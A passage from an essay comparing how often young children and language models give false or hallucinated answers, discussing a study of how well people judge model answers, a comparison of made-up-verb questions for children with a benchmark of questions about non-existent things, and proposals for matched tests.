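The critic complained that the model misleads people, so the test needs to include listeners and measure how often they believe the false answers. In the invented results, 20% of the children's answers are false or unsupported, compared with 23% of the model's. The model would still mislead people less often than the children if listeners believed its false or unsupported answers less than 87% as often as they believed the children's (20/23). Differences in how much people trust the speaker could easily outweigh such a small difference in error rates.

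In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge models' answers. Across two experiments, 301 American adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated.

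People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5. The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the probabilities contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without making them better at judging which were correct. A five-year-old who says only "the lion" would therefore be at a disadvantage in persuading people. People did trust answers less when the model's explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated that people would judge the answers better if such wording matched the model's internal confidence. They made this estimate by afterwards selecting the ratings where the two matched, and didn't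 test a system that worked this way.

The researchers had also chosen questions with a wide spread of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People's confidence would be less misplaced in everyday use if the model were nearly always right. But the finding that people couldn't pick out the wrong answers doesn't depend on how many there were.

A matched test could give adults a mixture of true and false answers from children and models and ask how likely each one is to be right. Without the true answers, an adult who believed nothing would look like a perfect judge. Cash and colleagues cite a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response, so only half of the adults should see who gave each answer. Comparing the two groups would show how much of any difference in how adults judge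 children and models comes from the answers themselves.

Some adults should also watch recordings of the children, because a transcript leaves out shrugs and pauses that might make them doubt an answer. Neither the professionals who judged the Sam Stone tapes nor the volunteers who checked models' answers for Zhou and colleagues assessed both children and models, so their results can't replace a direct comparison.

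### Made-up verbs and non-existent concepts

Without a matched test, the difference between a number from a study of children and one from a study of models can be misleading. The most similar pair of tests may be Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee's questions with made-up verbs ("Did I twireno the ball?") and *PhantomBench*'s questions about things that don't exist.

The children said "I don't know" to at most about 5% of the questions with made-up verbs. The models avoided hallucinating on about 67% of the questions about what a non-existent thing meant. This 62-point gap doesn't reliably show that the models did better, because the two studies differ in nearly every respect that matters.

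| | Fritzley and colleagues | *PhantomBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 120 children aged two to five | six language models |
| Question | whether the experimenter had done something | what a term or thing meant |
| Possible answers | "yes", "no" or "I don't know" | an explanation or an abstention |
| What the respondent had to go on | an action just seen | training text |
| What the figure counts | one phrase, "I don't know" | any reply that wasn't a hallucination |

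The last row is the biggest problem for the comparison. Many of the older children answered "no", and it would be odd to call that a hallucination. The children's figure also includes two-year-olds, none of whom said "I don't know". The models' average could have been very different with another choice of six models, since over the whole benchmark Llama 3.1 8B had a hallucination rate of 7.3% and Gemma 3 had one of 73.3%.

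A better comparison would be easy to run. Researchers could ask five-year-olds what "twireno" means, and show a model pictures of the ball and ask whether the experimenter twirenoed it. If the children and the model had the same permission to say "I don't know", their scores could be compared directly.
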